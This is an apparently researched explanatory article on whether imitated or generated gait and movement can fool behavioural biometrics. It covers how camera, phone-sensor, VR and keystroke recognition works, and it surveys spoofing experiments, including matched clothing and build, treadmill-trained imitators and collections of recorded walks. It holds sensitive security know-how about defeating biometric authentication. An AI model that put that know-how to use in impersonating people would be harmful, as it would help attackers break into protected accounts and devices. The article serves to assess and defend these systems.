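# Can generated gait and movement defeat identification by the way people move?

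## How people are identified by the way they move

A behavioural biometric is a measurable habit of movement or action that a system can use to recognise a person. Gait, the way someone walks, is the best-known example. Typing rhythm, mouse movements and the angle at which someone holds a phone also count. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for federal online services, list them alongside fingerprints and faces. A single biometric can involve both body and behaviour. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, gives the example of a fingerprint, whose ridges are biological but which is captured through the act of pressing a finger on a reader. Gait mixes the two further, because it depends on leg length and body weight as well as habit.

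Gait interests police forces and security firms because a camera can record it from far away and without the walker's cooperation. *PolarGait* (2026) puts this advantage over face, fingerprint and iris recognition first. Software can now generate human movement as video and as raw sensor data. The question for all these methods is whether generated movement can pass as a particular person's.

### From a corridor camera to a decision

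Suppose a woman walks past a camera in an office, and the building's software has to determine whether she is an employee whose walk it recorded last month. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides camera-based recognition into steps that fit this case.

The camera captures a few seconds of video, and a tracking program follows the woman from frame to frame to keep her images separate from those of other passers-by. The software then turns each frame into a silhouette, a black-and-white mask of her outline that leaves out the background and the colour and texture of her clothes. Without this step, the system might learn to recognise her coat. Some systems instead extract a skeleton, the estimated positions of her joints. A skeleton should vary less with clothing and camera angle, but its accuracy depends on the estimate. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou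 and colleagues, 2026) describes each frame with 184 numbers for the pose of the body and hands.

The way silhouettes are extracted has a large effect on recognition accuracy. *RobustGait* (2025) tested recognition models on silhouettes from different extraction programs and found that accuracy varied significantly with the program used.

Next, the software converts the silhouettes into a list of numbers. An older method, the gait energy image, averages the aligned silhouettes over a walking cycle into one grey picture, in which the trunk is sharp and the swinging legs are blurred. The brightness of each pixel gives the numbers. Current systems use a neural network that learns how to compute the numbers. In a common form of training, the network gets three recordings at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the numbers for the same person's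 two recordings are closer together than the numbers for different people's recordings, by at least a fixed margin.

The system then measures the distance between p, the list from the corridor, and r, the stored reference. A common measure is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. A small distance means the walks are similar, and the system declares a match when the distance falls below a threshold set by the operator. Some systems instead compute a similarity score and accept values above the threshold. In either case, a match means only that the result fell on the accepted side of the threshold, and ISO/IEC states that confirmation "does not determine truth".

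A silhouette also shows the person's build. Shen and colleagues note that silhouettes retain useful information about appearance even without colour, and that they represent the motion between frames poorly. Some successful networks ignore the order of the frames, and on outdoor recordings these did better than networks that read the frames in sequence, until deeper networks improved the results with ordered frames. Much of gait recognition may therefore be recognition of body shape. A forger may need to copy the target's outline as well as the stride, but copying the outline alone may also achieve partial success.

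### What other sensors record

The inertial sensors in a phone or watch are an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. When someone walks with a phone in their pocket, the sensors' readings form several wavy lines that repeat with each step. These lines don't show the body's outline, although build still influences them. *Deep Gait Recognition* (Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad, 2021) treats wearable systems and camera systems as separate branches of the field.

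Virtual-reality headsets track the head and hands, and often the eyes and face, because the virtual world has to respond to them. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on the privacy of such data, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) explain that an invented avatar gives weak anonymity because it still moves as its owner does. The way a person moves is hard to keep secret in virtual reality, since other users can film the avatar and estimate its owner's movements from the film. People also upload motion recordings voluntarily, and one research collection built from public uploads covers 105,000 users.

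A mouse recording contains the cursor's coordinates, the time of each event and whether a button was pressed or released. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) cut these recordings into stretches of 125 movements and turned each stretch into an image. One stretch was not enough for a practical decision, so they combined the scores of several. Adding speed to the image generally improved recognition, as did keeping the cursor's position on the screen, which suggests that people differ in where they habitually work on a screen.

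A keyboard records which keys are pressed and released, and when. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to calculate hold times (how long a key stays down), flight times (the interval between one key and the next), and other features such as the rate of typing errors. A sample in its tests is 150 keystrokes, about the length of a social media post. An electronic pen records position and pressure. *GAFSV-Net* (Singhal and Sundaram, 2026) derives speed, direction and change of pressure from these, converts them to a list of numbers, and compares the list with the average of the writer's reference signatures.

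### Two tasks and their errors

The corridor system can perform verification or identification. In verification, the woman claims to be a particular employee, perhaps by showing a badge, and the system compares her walk with that employee's record. In identification, she doesn't say who she is, and the system searches a set of people's records for a match.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that the system wrongly rejects. Both rates count only completed comparisons, so a walker whose legs are hidden behind a trolley may not be counted in either. Many papers call a false match a "false acceptance", which can mislead. If someone truthfully says that they are not yet in a database, a false match causes the system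 to reject them, as Jim Wayman, who works on the ISO vocabulary, explains in Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. Kaluarachchi and colleagues report an equal error rate of 14.2% for people typing on a tablet when most of the training data came from their phones. At that threshold, the system wrongly rejects about one in seven genuine samples and wrongly accepts about one in seven samples from strangers. The equal error rate is convenient for comparing methods, but NIST observes that operators usually choose a threshold with a low FMR, because a rejected user can try again or log in another way.

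For searches, researchers mostly report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the nearest record belongs to the right person. CASIA-B, which Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad describe as the most widely used gait dataset, contains 124 people. In the usual test, the network trains on 74 of them, and the other 50 supply both the records on file and the new walks to be matched against them. Random guessing would score 2%. Every walker in the test is on file, and the measure uses no threshold. A stranger would also have a nearest record, but rank-1 accuracy doesn't measure how often a system would mistake the stranger for that person.

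Searching more people produces more false candidates, even when no one tries to deceive the system. At an FMR of 1%, a system performing a single verification wrongly accepts one stranger in 100, which might be tolerable as one check among several. If the system instead compares the woman in the corridor with 10,000 other people and returns everyone within the threshold, it returns about 100 false candidates. If she is on file too and the system finds her, she is one of roughly 101 names. An FMR of one in 10,000, the maximum NIST allows for authentication, reduces the expected number of false candidates to one. Even then, if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

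### Impostors who try and impostors who do not

Most published error rates are for zero-effort impostors, who make no attempt to resemble the target. *iCTGAN* (2022) describes the procedure for gait recognition by phone, which tests the model built for one user on the ordinary data of all the others. An active impostor tries to resemble the target, with or without technical help. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020), a survey of attacks on phone security, reports that early studies of gait authentication used only zero-effort impostors because they aimed to find out whether the idea worked at all.

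Signature research has long distinguished "random forgeries", which are other writers' own signatures offered under the wrong name, from "skilled forgeries", which are made by people who have practised the target's signature. Singhal and Sundaram test the two separately on the larger of their datasets. Gait research often has only the equivalent of random forgeries, so a low false match rate is not evidence that a system resists deliberate forgery. ISO/IEC now discourages calling comparisons between different people "impostor trials", because they do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors are present. NIST gives the same weakness of the false match rate as a reason to restrict the use of biometrics in authentication.

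Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. A presentation attack shows a false sample to the sensor, as when an impersonator walks past the camera or someone holds up a screen. An injection attack puts false data into the system behind the sensor, so that the software processes a recording or a generated signal as if the sensor had just produced it. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, draws a biometric system as a chain from capture to decision, with presentation attacks at the capture device and injection attacks on the link that follows it. The standards also treat the two kinds separately, and the document for injection attacks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a working draft.

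Many systems defend against presentation attacks with a liveness test, which checks that the sample comes from a living person present at the time. The test can detect video shown on a screen, but a human impersonator passes it because they are alive and present.

### How software generates movement

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as ten-second stretches of accelerometer data. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated and real samples and learns to tell them apart. Training alternates between adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes and adjusting the discriminator so that it makes fewer. If training succeeds, the generated samples become hard to distinguish from real ones. But this process only makes them resemble human data in general.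 To produce data like one person's, the network needs some information about that person, and researchers have to measure separately whether the samples reproduce that person's way of moving.

A diffusion model generates images, videos or motion sequences by removing noise. In training, software adds random noise to real examples until they are unrecognisable, and a neural network learns to reverse the process in small steps. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Text, a photograph or a series of poses can guide the result, and the model fills in whatever they leave unspecified using patterns from its training data. A photograph shows a person's face and build but not how they walk, so a video generated from the photograph alone shows a plausible walk that may not be theirs.

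Both kinds of model can produce motion data or video. Motion data describes movement directly, as joint positions or sensor readings over time. Ten seconds from a phone that takes 100 readings a second on six channels comes to 6,000 numbers, all describing movement. Ten seconds of high-definition colour video at 25 frames a second comes to about 1.6 billion numbers, most of which describe skin, cloth, walls and light. The gait is only implicit in how the pixels change, so a video can look excellent even if the walk in it is generic. Motion data can closely match someone's walk, but software has to add a body before a viewer can see it. Gait transfer is an attempt to combine realistic video with an accurate gait. It starts with footage of someone else and generates video of a target who appears to walk with the target's own gait.

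### Three ways to deceive

Studies of forged movement concern three situations, and evidence from one carries over poorly to the others.

A person who imitates the target at the sensor is limited by their own body. Practice cannot change the length of their legs, and the imitation has to work in real time. The impersonator may also not know which features the system compares. Software could help with training or feedback, but the impersonator still has to perform the walk.

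An attacker who inserts false data behind the sensor does not need anyone to perform the movement. The attacker can prepare the signal in advance, and it needs to resemble the target only in the numbers that the system extracts. However, the attacker must first gain access, and a generated signal is useless if the system accepts data only from a sensor whose identity it has checked. Laboratory studies often feed generated data directly to the recognition software, so they measure how well the software tells people apart once an attacker has access, but not how hard that access is to gain.

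A false recording offered as evidence may not have to pass an automatic threshold. Investigators examine it, perhaps with an expert in forensic gait analysis, who compares the walk in two recordings to help decide whether they show the same person. The scene and clothing must be convincing as well as the gait, and people can replay the recording for weeks, ask where the file came from and check whether the suspect was somewhere else. But a human viewer may miss a difference in stride that software would measure, and may decide who the person is from a familiar face before anyone studies the walk.

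Whether an attack works depends on the sensor as well as the situation. Someone who learns to reproduce the target's accelerometer trace may look nothing like the target on camera, and a convincing video does not provide an accelerometer trace to inject. Sepas-Moghaddam and Etemad wrote in 2021 that gait is difficult for impostors to forge because cameras can record it discreetly, and that this makes it reliable for crime analysis. This argument has some force against an impersonator who does not know where the cameras are, but none against someone who injects a signal or fabricates a recording, because neither attack requires walking past a camera.

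## What recognition tests show about how distinctive movement is

A forged walk or gesture has to reproduce the features that recognition systems use to tell people apart. Accuracy tests give some idea of what those features are, even though nobody in them tries to impersonate anyone. The tests measure whether recordings of one person resemble each other more than they resemble recordings of other people.

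### Gait inside and outside the laboratory

CASIA-B contains footage of 124 people walking, filmed from 11 angles, with and without a bag or a coat. Shen and colleagues report that by 2023, recognition accuracy on this set exceeded 93% even when the walkers' appearance changed. On OUMVLP, a laboratory set with more than 10,000 people, the best rank-1 accuracy was 98.3%.

People are harder to recognize in recordings of them going about their business. GREW contains more than 20,000 people filmed outdoors, and Gait3D is another large set of real-world footage. GaitSet, a network from 2019, ranks the right person first in 46.3% of searches on GREW and 36.7% on Gait3D. A newer network, DeepGaitV2, reaches 77.7% and 74.4%. In *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2025) raised DeepGaitV2's scores to 81.2% and 78.3% by training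 it alongside a diffusion model that generated extra silhouette sequences of each walker. The generated walks were used only for training, and the accuracy figures are for real walks.

Xiong and colleagues also trained and tested their method on SUSTech1K, a set that varies the conditions one at a time.

| Dataset | Recordings | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | Laboratory, changed appearance | over 93% | Shen and colleagues |
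| OUMVLP | Laboratory | 98.3% | Shen and colleagues |
| SUSTech1K | Controlled, normal walking | 87.9% | Xiong and colleagues |
| SUSTech1K | Controlled, changed clothes | 55.4% | Xiong and colleagues |
| SUSTech1K | Controlled, at night | 38.6% | Xiong and colleagues |
| GREW | Outdoors | 81.2% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Gait3D | Real-world | 78.3% | Xiong and colleagues |

The number of people explains only part of the gap between laboratory and real-world results, because OUMVLP is large too. Shen and colleagues also attribute the gap to varying image resolution, objects that block the view, and people who appear in only a few frames. On SUSTech1K, darkness reduces performance the most because it ruins the silhouettes. A rival system that also used skeletons did better at night, with 47.5%. Dataset makers have also used different programs to extract silhouettes, which, according to *RobustGait*,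 biases comparisons between recognition systems.

Poor recordings also affect how good an imitation has to be. To accept genuine users in new clothes or bad light, an operator has to set a loose threshold, which also lets through rougher imitations. The 98.3% from the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how closely a forger would have to match someone's gait on a real-world camera.

### Build, clothes or stride

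A change of clothes cut the accuracy of Xiong and colleagues' system on SUSTech1K by more than 32 percentage points. New clothes usually alter a person's outline far more than their stride, so the system must have relied heavily on the outline. The loss was smaller on CCPG, a dataset built around changes of clothing, where the same method reached 80.1% when people changed their whole outfit and 90.9% when the change was a backpack.

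These results measure failures to recognise someone, which are easier to cause than false matches. A coat can make a walker harder to identify without making them look like a particular other person. Testing whether clothes can create that resemblance requires experiments in which impostors dress like their targets.

Networks that ignore the order of the frames can also achieve most of the accuracy of those that use it. GaitBase, which Xiong and colleagues class as a method that does not model time, scored 71.1% on GREW after their extra training. DeepGaitV2, which does model time, scored 81.2% after the same training. The two networks differ in other ways, so the ten-point gap only roughly indicates how much timing contributes. GaitBase's score can also reflect movement as well as build, because a set of outlines in any order still shows how far the legs open and the arms swing. To fool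 such a system, an impostor would need to match the target's outlines but not the rhythm of their walk.

Silhouettes encourage systems to rely on build more than movement, because an arm that swings in front of the trunk disappears into the outline. *Sketch It Out* (2026) describes this loss of internal structure as a limitation of silhouette systems. Researchers have long suspected that build matters more than movement. The depth-camera study *Relative distance features for gait recognition with Kinect* (2016) cites two earlier experiments, one on video and one on skeletons, in which body measurements identified people better than gait features did.

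The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait* (Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues, 2022), an experiment that removed or distorted one feature of the data at a time. It used recordings of 57 people who walked with 62 reflective markers on their bodies. Infrared cameras tracked only the markers, in three dimensions, so the recogniser could not use clothing. Each person contributed 20 single strides, and each stride became a sequence of 100 poses. For each change to the data, the researchers trained a new recogniser on three quarters of the altered strides and tested it on the rest. Without retraining, a useful feature could look worthless, because a recogniser trained on complete data may not use it if another feature carries the same information.

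When the researchers removed all movement by keeping only a single pose from each stride, the recogniser still identified 94% of the strides. With the average pose it identified 91%. Random guessing would get less than 2%. Accuracy did not fall when they kept only the differences between successive poses, or when they gave everyone the same stride amplitude or the same walking rhythm. The recogniser identified every stride from the legs alone, 97% from everything except the legs, and less than 60% from the head alone.

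Someone with the target's build and posture would therefore already match much of what a recogniser can use, even with the wrong walk, while someone who copied only the target's step length and rhythm would match very little. Because movement alone also identified everybody, a system trained on movement could still catch an impostor with the right build. Hanisch and colleagues conclude that gait data is highly redundant, which makes it harder to anonymise and probably harder to forge.

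There are three reasons for caution. The differences between poses partly reflect build, since a longer leg sweeps through a longer arc. Each person's strides were used in both training and testing, so anything constant about a person's recordings, such as the exact placement of the markers, could have helped the recogniser. The group of fifty-seven people was also small, and the balance between build and movement changes as the group grows.

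### Fifty-five thousand players of one game

In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used recordings that 55,541 people had uploaded to a leaderboard for Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. For each sliced block, the software summarised the position and rotation of the head and both hands in the second before and the second after the cut. It added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the cut's speed and angle. The researchers trained a set of decision trees on the resulting 232 numbers per block, using about five minutes of play per person. Training and test recordings came from separate sessions, almost always on different days.

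The software picked the right player out of 55,541 in 48% of cases from two seconds of play. Accuracy rose to 73.20% with ten seconds, 92.78% with a minute and 94.33% with 100 seconds.

The eight most useful numbers were stand-ins for height and arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that these carry about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart. On that estimate, height and arm length would narrow 55,541 players to about 14, and movement would have to distinguish between those who remained. Over the whole model, body measurements supplied 22.9% of the information and movement 73.9%. This fits with the single-pose result from the 57 walkers. Build may be nearly enough to separate a few dozen people, but it isn't enough for a large crowd. A system tested on a small group can therefore score well for recognising movement while relying mostly on height.

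More practiced players were easier to identify. Those with at least 100 recordings on the leaderboard were identifiable with more than 99.5% accuracy, while those with five or fewer were much harder to identify. The amount of training data does not explain this, since the software took the same number of samples from everyone. Nair and colleagues attribute the difference to muscle memory. If they are right, an expert's movements are less likely to match a stranger's by chance, but an imitator also has more recordings of the expert to learn from, and the movements in them are more consistent.

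Some of the accuracy may come from the equipment rather than how players move. The players used more than 20 types of headset, and identification worked better on some than on others. Nair and colleagues did not give the model device names, but a headset's tracking quirks could still show up in the motion data, and they would recur across sessions if a player always used the same headset.

A later benchmark gives a better idea of which aspects of headset motion matter. In *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of network on 71 people playing the action game Half-Life: Alyx and tested them on a second session from another day. The networks identified people best from the acceleration of the head and hands, next best from velocity, and markedly worse from positions and orientations. Forged motion data that reproduced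 where a person's hands go but not how they speed up and slow down would miss much of what these networks use.

### Another game, another week

People are unusually easy to identify in Beat Saber because everyone responds to the same blocks with the same few movements. Nair and colleagues say their results may not carry over to other applications.

Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, tested how well players could be identified in four games, with 30 players per game. They trained on the first eight minutes of each recording and tested on the next two. The best accuracy from movement was 99.7% for a forklift simulator, in which players sat and repeated the same actions, and 95.8% for Beat Saber. It was about 80% for a cooking game and a shooter, where players often moved by pressing a button.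 Removing each player's average height lowered accuracy by at most 11 points, in the shooter. But when the researchers trained on one game and tested the same players on another, accuracy fell below 30% for every game and every type of data. Chance was about 3%, so the data may still have carried a little identifying information from one game to another.

More advanced models have not clearly solved this. In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) tested two current types of model across several applications. In the journal version, Schach and colleagues (2026) conclude that such methods have "low generalization capacity", though they expect the privacy risk to grow quickly as models improve. Frizzo and colleagues credit the same work with 78.5% accuracy across applications, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.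 Schach and colleagues' conclusion deserves more weight because they ran the tests.

In an earlier study with more optimistic results, *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*, Rack, Kobs and colleagues (2023) trained a network on some players of Half-Life: Alyx and then used it, without retraining, to identify 27 others. Accuracy was close to perfect when they used all the data from one day as reference and all the data from another as the test. A version of the network also worked, though less well, on 41 people throwing a virtual ball, an action it had not been trained on. But both the reference and the new recording showed ball throws, so the study did not test whether the network could recognise a person's throw from the way they played the game.

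Movement habits also change over time. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, followed 183 students through eight weekly classes in virtual reality, which consisted largely of group discussion. Using about five minutes of motion, their network identified 71.7% of the students when training and test data came from the same class meetings. When it trained on the first six weeks and had to identify people in the last two, accuracy fell to 49.2%. Using two full sessions of about 25 minutes each raised accuracy across weeks to 77.6%.

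Miller and colleagues isolated the effect of time by training the network on data from one week and testing it on data from another, for every pair of weeks. They estimated how often it would rank the right person above one other person chosen at random, where guessing gives 50%. This fell from 86.3% after one week to 74.4% after seven. They also found that short samples from several sessions identified people better than long samples from fewer sessions, presumably because several days show more of a person's normal variation.

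An old recording of the target, or one of a different activity, may therefore be a poor model for a forger to copy. The system's own reference data has the same problem. Unless the system updates that data regularly, it has to accept looser matches or reject genuine users.

### Identification without seeing any movement

Even signals that contain no picture of the body and no record of its motion can carry traces of behaviour. In Baldoni and colleagues' experiment, a computer drew the game and streamed it to the player's headset. The researchers ignored the content of this stream and recorded only the number and size of the data packets sent in each direction. Their best models used ten seconds of this traffic to identify the right player out of 30 in 82% to 84% of cases, depending on the game. For the shooter and the cooking game, this was more accurate than identification from head and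 hand movements.

Their explanation is that the amount of data depends on what the game has to draw, which depends on where the player looks and what they do. This is plausible, but the test used a single session per game. Two players at different points in the game would produce different traffic even if they behaved the same way, and part of the accuracy may come from that. The result suggests that a convincing forgery of someone's movements could still fail if the system also checked the traffic those movements should cause.

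### Why accuracy is not a measure of security

An accuracy figure means little without the number of candidates. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that 50% accuracy is worthless with two candidates and remarkable with 55,000. Miller and colleagues reported 49.2% accuracy among 183 students, which they estimate is equivalent to 68.2% among 30.

Accuracy can be converted into an error rate per stranger, but the result depends on assuming that each of the other 55,540 Beat Saber players has the same small chance q of scoring higher than the right player, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is then (1 − q)^55,540. Setting this equal to 94.33% gives a q of about one in a million, which appears about a hundred times lower than the false match rate of one in 10,000 that NIST allows.

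The conversion fails, first because the errors are not independent. Some recordings resemble those of many people. The same calculation for Miller and colleagues' 49.2% gives a q of about one in 260, but when they measured directly how often the network ranked a random other student above the right one, the rate was 6.6%, or about one in 15.

Even a correct q would not measure how often an impostor could pass a login. In these tests, the system receives a genuine user's movements, and a stranger's record wins only if it scores higher than the user's own. At a login, the system receives the impostor's movements, which only have to score above a threshold, even if the real user would score higher. Baldoni and colleagues note that authentication would need an extra output for intruders, which their models lacked.

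Recognition tests give strong evidence that, under favourable conditions, strangers' natural movements differ enough to single out one person among tens of thousands. The tests don't measure how far those differences shrink when someone deliberately tries to reduce them, though researchers sometimes write as if they did. Rack and colleagues illustrate their system with a scene in which two avatars both claim to be a man called Marc and the software exposes the false one, but their experiments only tested whether the system could tell which of a set of enrolled people was moving. Baldoni and colleagues call subtle movement patterns "extremely hard to mimic" and suggest that their accuracy after 90 seconds makes logging in without a password credible even for high-security uses. However, they recorded only 30 people per game, once each, and none of them tried to mimic anyone.

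## Experiments in which people imitate another person's walk

Since 2006, a few researchers have asked people to walk like somebody else, and their results range from no effect to a tenfold rise in the false match rate. Most of the experiments used motion sensors worn on the body or carried in a pocket. The main experiments with cameras, which used recordings from the University of Southampton, changed what people wore rather than how they walked.

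### Quick attempts without training

Gafurov, Snekkenes and Bours (2007), in *Spoof Attacks on Gait Authentication System*, recorded 760 walks by 100 people who wore an accelerometer on the hip. Their software averaged each person's acceleration into one typical walking cycle and compared it with a stored cycle. When everyone walked naturally, the equal error rate was about 13%.

The participants then imitated each other in pairs. According to *Gait Mimicking* (Mjaaland, 2009), a master's thesis that followed up this work, each person made one attempt while walking behind their partner and one alone, and knew only that the system measured the acceleration of a normal walk. The system did not clearly accept imitators more often than people who walked as usual. In an earlier pilot with 22 people, the imitators seemed to do slightly worse than if they had not tried, though that could have been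 chance.

*Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication* (Gafurov, 2008) also compared the imitated walks with the imitators' own records and found that people could easily avoid being recognised as themselves by changing how they walked. Walking like a particular other person was much harder.

Impostors gained more from choosing a target who already walked like them than from imitating someone's walk. When the software compared each participant's natural walk only with that of the participant whose gait was most similar, it made enough false matches for Gafurov to call this a serious threat. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched two people of the same sex significantly more often than a man and a woman, and two men more often than two women. An impostor can often guess someone's sex from their name, but finding the person with the most similar gait requires gait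 data from the people on file.

### Practice with feedback

In *Gait analysis*, Stang (2007) tested whether feedback helps people imitate a walk. Thirteen people wore a motion sensor and tried to reproduce five walks that Stang had recorded himself, one natural and four artificial, such as fast shuffling steps. A large screen showed their acceleration graph alongside his. Each person made 15 five-second attempts at each walk and received a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt. Stang concluded that learning to walk like someone else seemed "rather easy".

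Mjaaland disputes this, with good reason. The score was based on Pearson's correlation, which measures whether two signals rise and fall together. Correlation stays the same if one signal is twice as strong as the other, so someone who steps at the right moments can score well even with the wrong force. Some participants told Mjaaland that they could pass just by matching the timing of the footsteps. Stang also set the passing scores at 40, 50 and 60 without first checking how often ordinary walkers would reach them.

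Mjaaland's own experiment involved far more training. He first recorded 50 people with a hip sensor and measured the difference between their walking cycles by dynamic time warping, which finds the least change needed to turn one signal into another by stretching, shrinking and altering it. The equal error rate was 6.2%, at a distance threshold of about 8.6. An imitator had to get below that threshold to pass.

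He then chose one target and six imitators, some of whom already walked somewhat like the target. Each imitator trained for five sessions of about an hour. They watched videos of the target and themselves, saw their distance after every round, and in the third session walked behind the target. Most soon reached what Mjaaland calls a plateau, a distance they kept returning to despite trying to improve. One man's distance began at 12.1 and rose as high as 15.9 on average in one round. A seventh imitator trained for about 60 hours over six weeks. His results suggested that one person may have several plateaus, but were not conclusive.

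The results of two imitators complicate the conclusion that training doesn't work. One had a natural distance of 7.6, which would have passed, but averaged between 9.7 and 13.8 in the training rounds. His ordinary walk also scored between about 10 and 13 in later sessions, so the 7.6 may have been low by chance, rather than training having made him worse. Another imitator began at 9.8 and averaged 8.1 and 8.3 in two of his 15 rounds, both below the threshold. He could not keep this up, and said that new instructions made him forget what had worked. Mjaaland concludes that the imitators learned far too little to threaten gait recognition. That is fair for their typical attempts, but a system that allows repeated tries must also reject their best ones.

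Trained mime artists also failed to defeat gait authentication in a 2017 experiment by Muhammad Muaaz and René Mayrhofer, which Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023) describe in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*. Five mimes imitated four people carrying phones. They watched and rehearsed for ten minutes, then received live feedback on how closely they matched. In the best attempt, 25% of the walk matched, but the system required 50%. The more the mimes tried, the more irregular their walking cycles became, and the software discarded 27% of their attempts as outliers.

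These failures are still weak evidence that nobody can learn to imitate another person's walk. If one person in three could learn, there would be about a 13% chance that none of five randomly chosen people could.

### Similar build and the same clothes

In *Human-Based Fraudulent Attempts on Gait Based Profiles*, Abdrabou, Sherif and colleagues (2018) registered the walks of 30 people using a phone in the right trouser pocket. They then recruited 15 imitators and matched each with a target of similar height and build, which gave the imitators a physical advantage. The imitators studied videos from three angles for as long as they liked and made three attempts each. The system accepted 37.8% of the attempts, or 17 out of 45.

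This rate is high, but it may not be due to imitation. The researchers did not measure how often the system accepted the same 15 people when they walked naturally. The system was not very accurate, since it rejected 22.3% of genuine attempts, and a similar build may have produced some of the matches without any imitation.

The Southampton experiments tested the effect of clothing, without any acting. In *Can gait biometrics be spoofed?*, Hadid, Bustard and Nixon (2012) used two recognition methods to test whether clothing could fool camera systems, which rely heavily on the body's outline. In *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues (2013) examined one of these methods in more detail and proposed a defence.

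Twenty-two people walked through a tunnel lined with cameras, both in their own clothes and in white overalls. The method had an equal error rate of 4% on ordinary recordings of 113 people from an existing database, which the researchers used for comparison. The rate rose to 28% when everyone in the tunnel wore overalls. Pairing people in ordinary clothes with the participant most similar in build had less effect than the overalls. At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine attempts, the system accepted 60% of impostors in matching overalls, and 80% if they also had a similar build.

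People can therefore become much harder to tell apart without changing their stride. Staff uniforms in hospitals, banks and laboratories would create these conditions anyway. But the participants wore the overalls over their own clothes, which probably hid some of the differences in their build, so the results may overstate what an impostor could achieve by copying ordinary clothes.

The original method divided the image into four regions and used a classifier that had learned from ordinary walkers which features to rely on. As a defence, Hadid and colleagues compared ten horizontal bands of the body separately, so that a disguised part would have less effect on the rest, and replaced the classifier with a simple distance measure. With 10% of genuine users still rejected, the false match rate fell from 60% to 15% when the impostor's clothes matched the target's, and from 80% to 20% when both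 clothes and build matched. The new method did slightly worse on people who were not trying to deceive it.

These are large improvements, but a false match rate of 15% is still 1,500 times the maximum that NIST allows for authentication. The bands also depend on a fixed camera, since a change of viewpoint would move parts of the body from one band to another. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* (Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2015), a later journal version that covers both recognition methods, still calls the defence "an initial solution".

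### A treadmill and feedback from the phone

In 2015, Rajesh Kumar and two colleagues recorded 18 people walking along a corridor with a phone in their trouser pocket, then trained one imitator to copy each of them in turn. The imitator walked on a treadmill, which made features such as speed and step length easier to control. The researchers compared the imitator's accelerometer readings with the target's and told the imitator what to change. They wanted the readings to be similar, whether or not the two walks looked alike.

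*Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) reports an average false match rate of 43.66% for this first study. However, the paper's table of the study's results for five recognition programs gives an average of 38.30%, with a range from 30.14% to 43.55%. The lower average is safer to use because it follows from the individual results, but either figure is a large increase over the 5.66% rate for ordinary strangers.

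The first test favoured the imitator, who trained on the same features that the system used for recognition. For the 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues built systems that chose different features for each user. They also added the phone's gyroscope, magnetometer and orientation readings, and tested six recognition programs on every combination of sensors they considered. The average false match rate was 4% for ordinary strangers and 26% for the imitator. With the accelerometer alone and the original five programs, the imitator's rate was 22.85%, well below the 38.30% of the first study. Part of the imitator's earlier success probably came from knowing the system's features or from those features being weaker.

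The 2020 study tested a wider range of systems but reused the recordings of the same 18 targets and the same imitator, so it cannot show whether another imitator would do as well. Results varied greatly between targets. The system accepted 61% of the imitator's samples for one of the most exposed users and none for another. Targets whose height and weight were close to the imitator's were generally easier to copy. For some of them, training took fewer than ten rounds, while for others the imitator had not met the researchers' criterion after 40.

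Extra sensors improved accuracy with ordinary walkers but gave little protection against the imitator. Systems with only an accelerometer and systems with all four sensors both accepted an average of 24% of the imitator's samples. The program that made the fewest errors overall with ordinary walkers was the most vulnerable to imitation. It accepted 2% of strangers' samples but 41% of the imitator's.

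The 26% rate is for single samples, each ten seconds of walking. A real system could require several matches in a row, which would make a break-in less likely. Kumar and colleagues suggest a car that unlocks after five. If the samples were independent, an imitator with a 26% chance on each would pass about once in 800 tries, and one with a 61% chance about once in 12. The real odds would be better for the imitator, because the samples overlapped and one good walk tends to produce several good samples. The rule would also often reject the owner. The systems rejected 11% of genuine samples on average, so if those samples were independent too, the owner would fail to produce five matches in a row about 44% of the time.

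The attack also needs more preparation than watching someone in the street. The researchers had recordings from the target's phone sensors, and a real attacker would need such recordings as well as the protected phone.

### A collection of recorded walks

Training an imitator for each target is slow, so the 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues tested whether a ready-made collection of walks might contain a match, much as a password attack tries words from a dictionary. Nine people of different ages, heights and weights walked on a treadmill in up to 21 styles each, which produced 178 recorded walks. The targets were 55 other people who had walked normally in a corridor with a phone in the right pocket. The nine walkers did not try to copy any of the targets.

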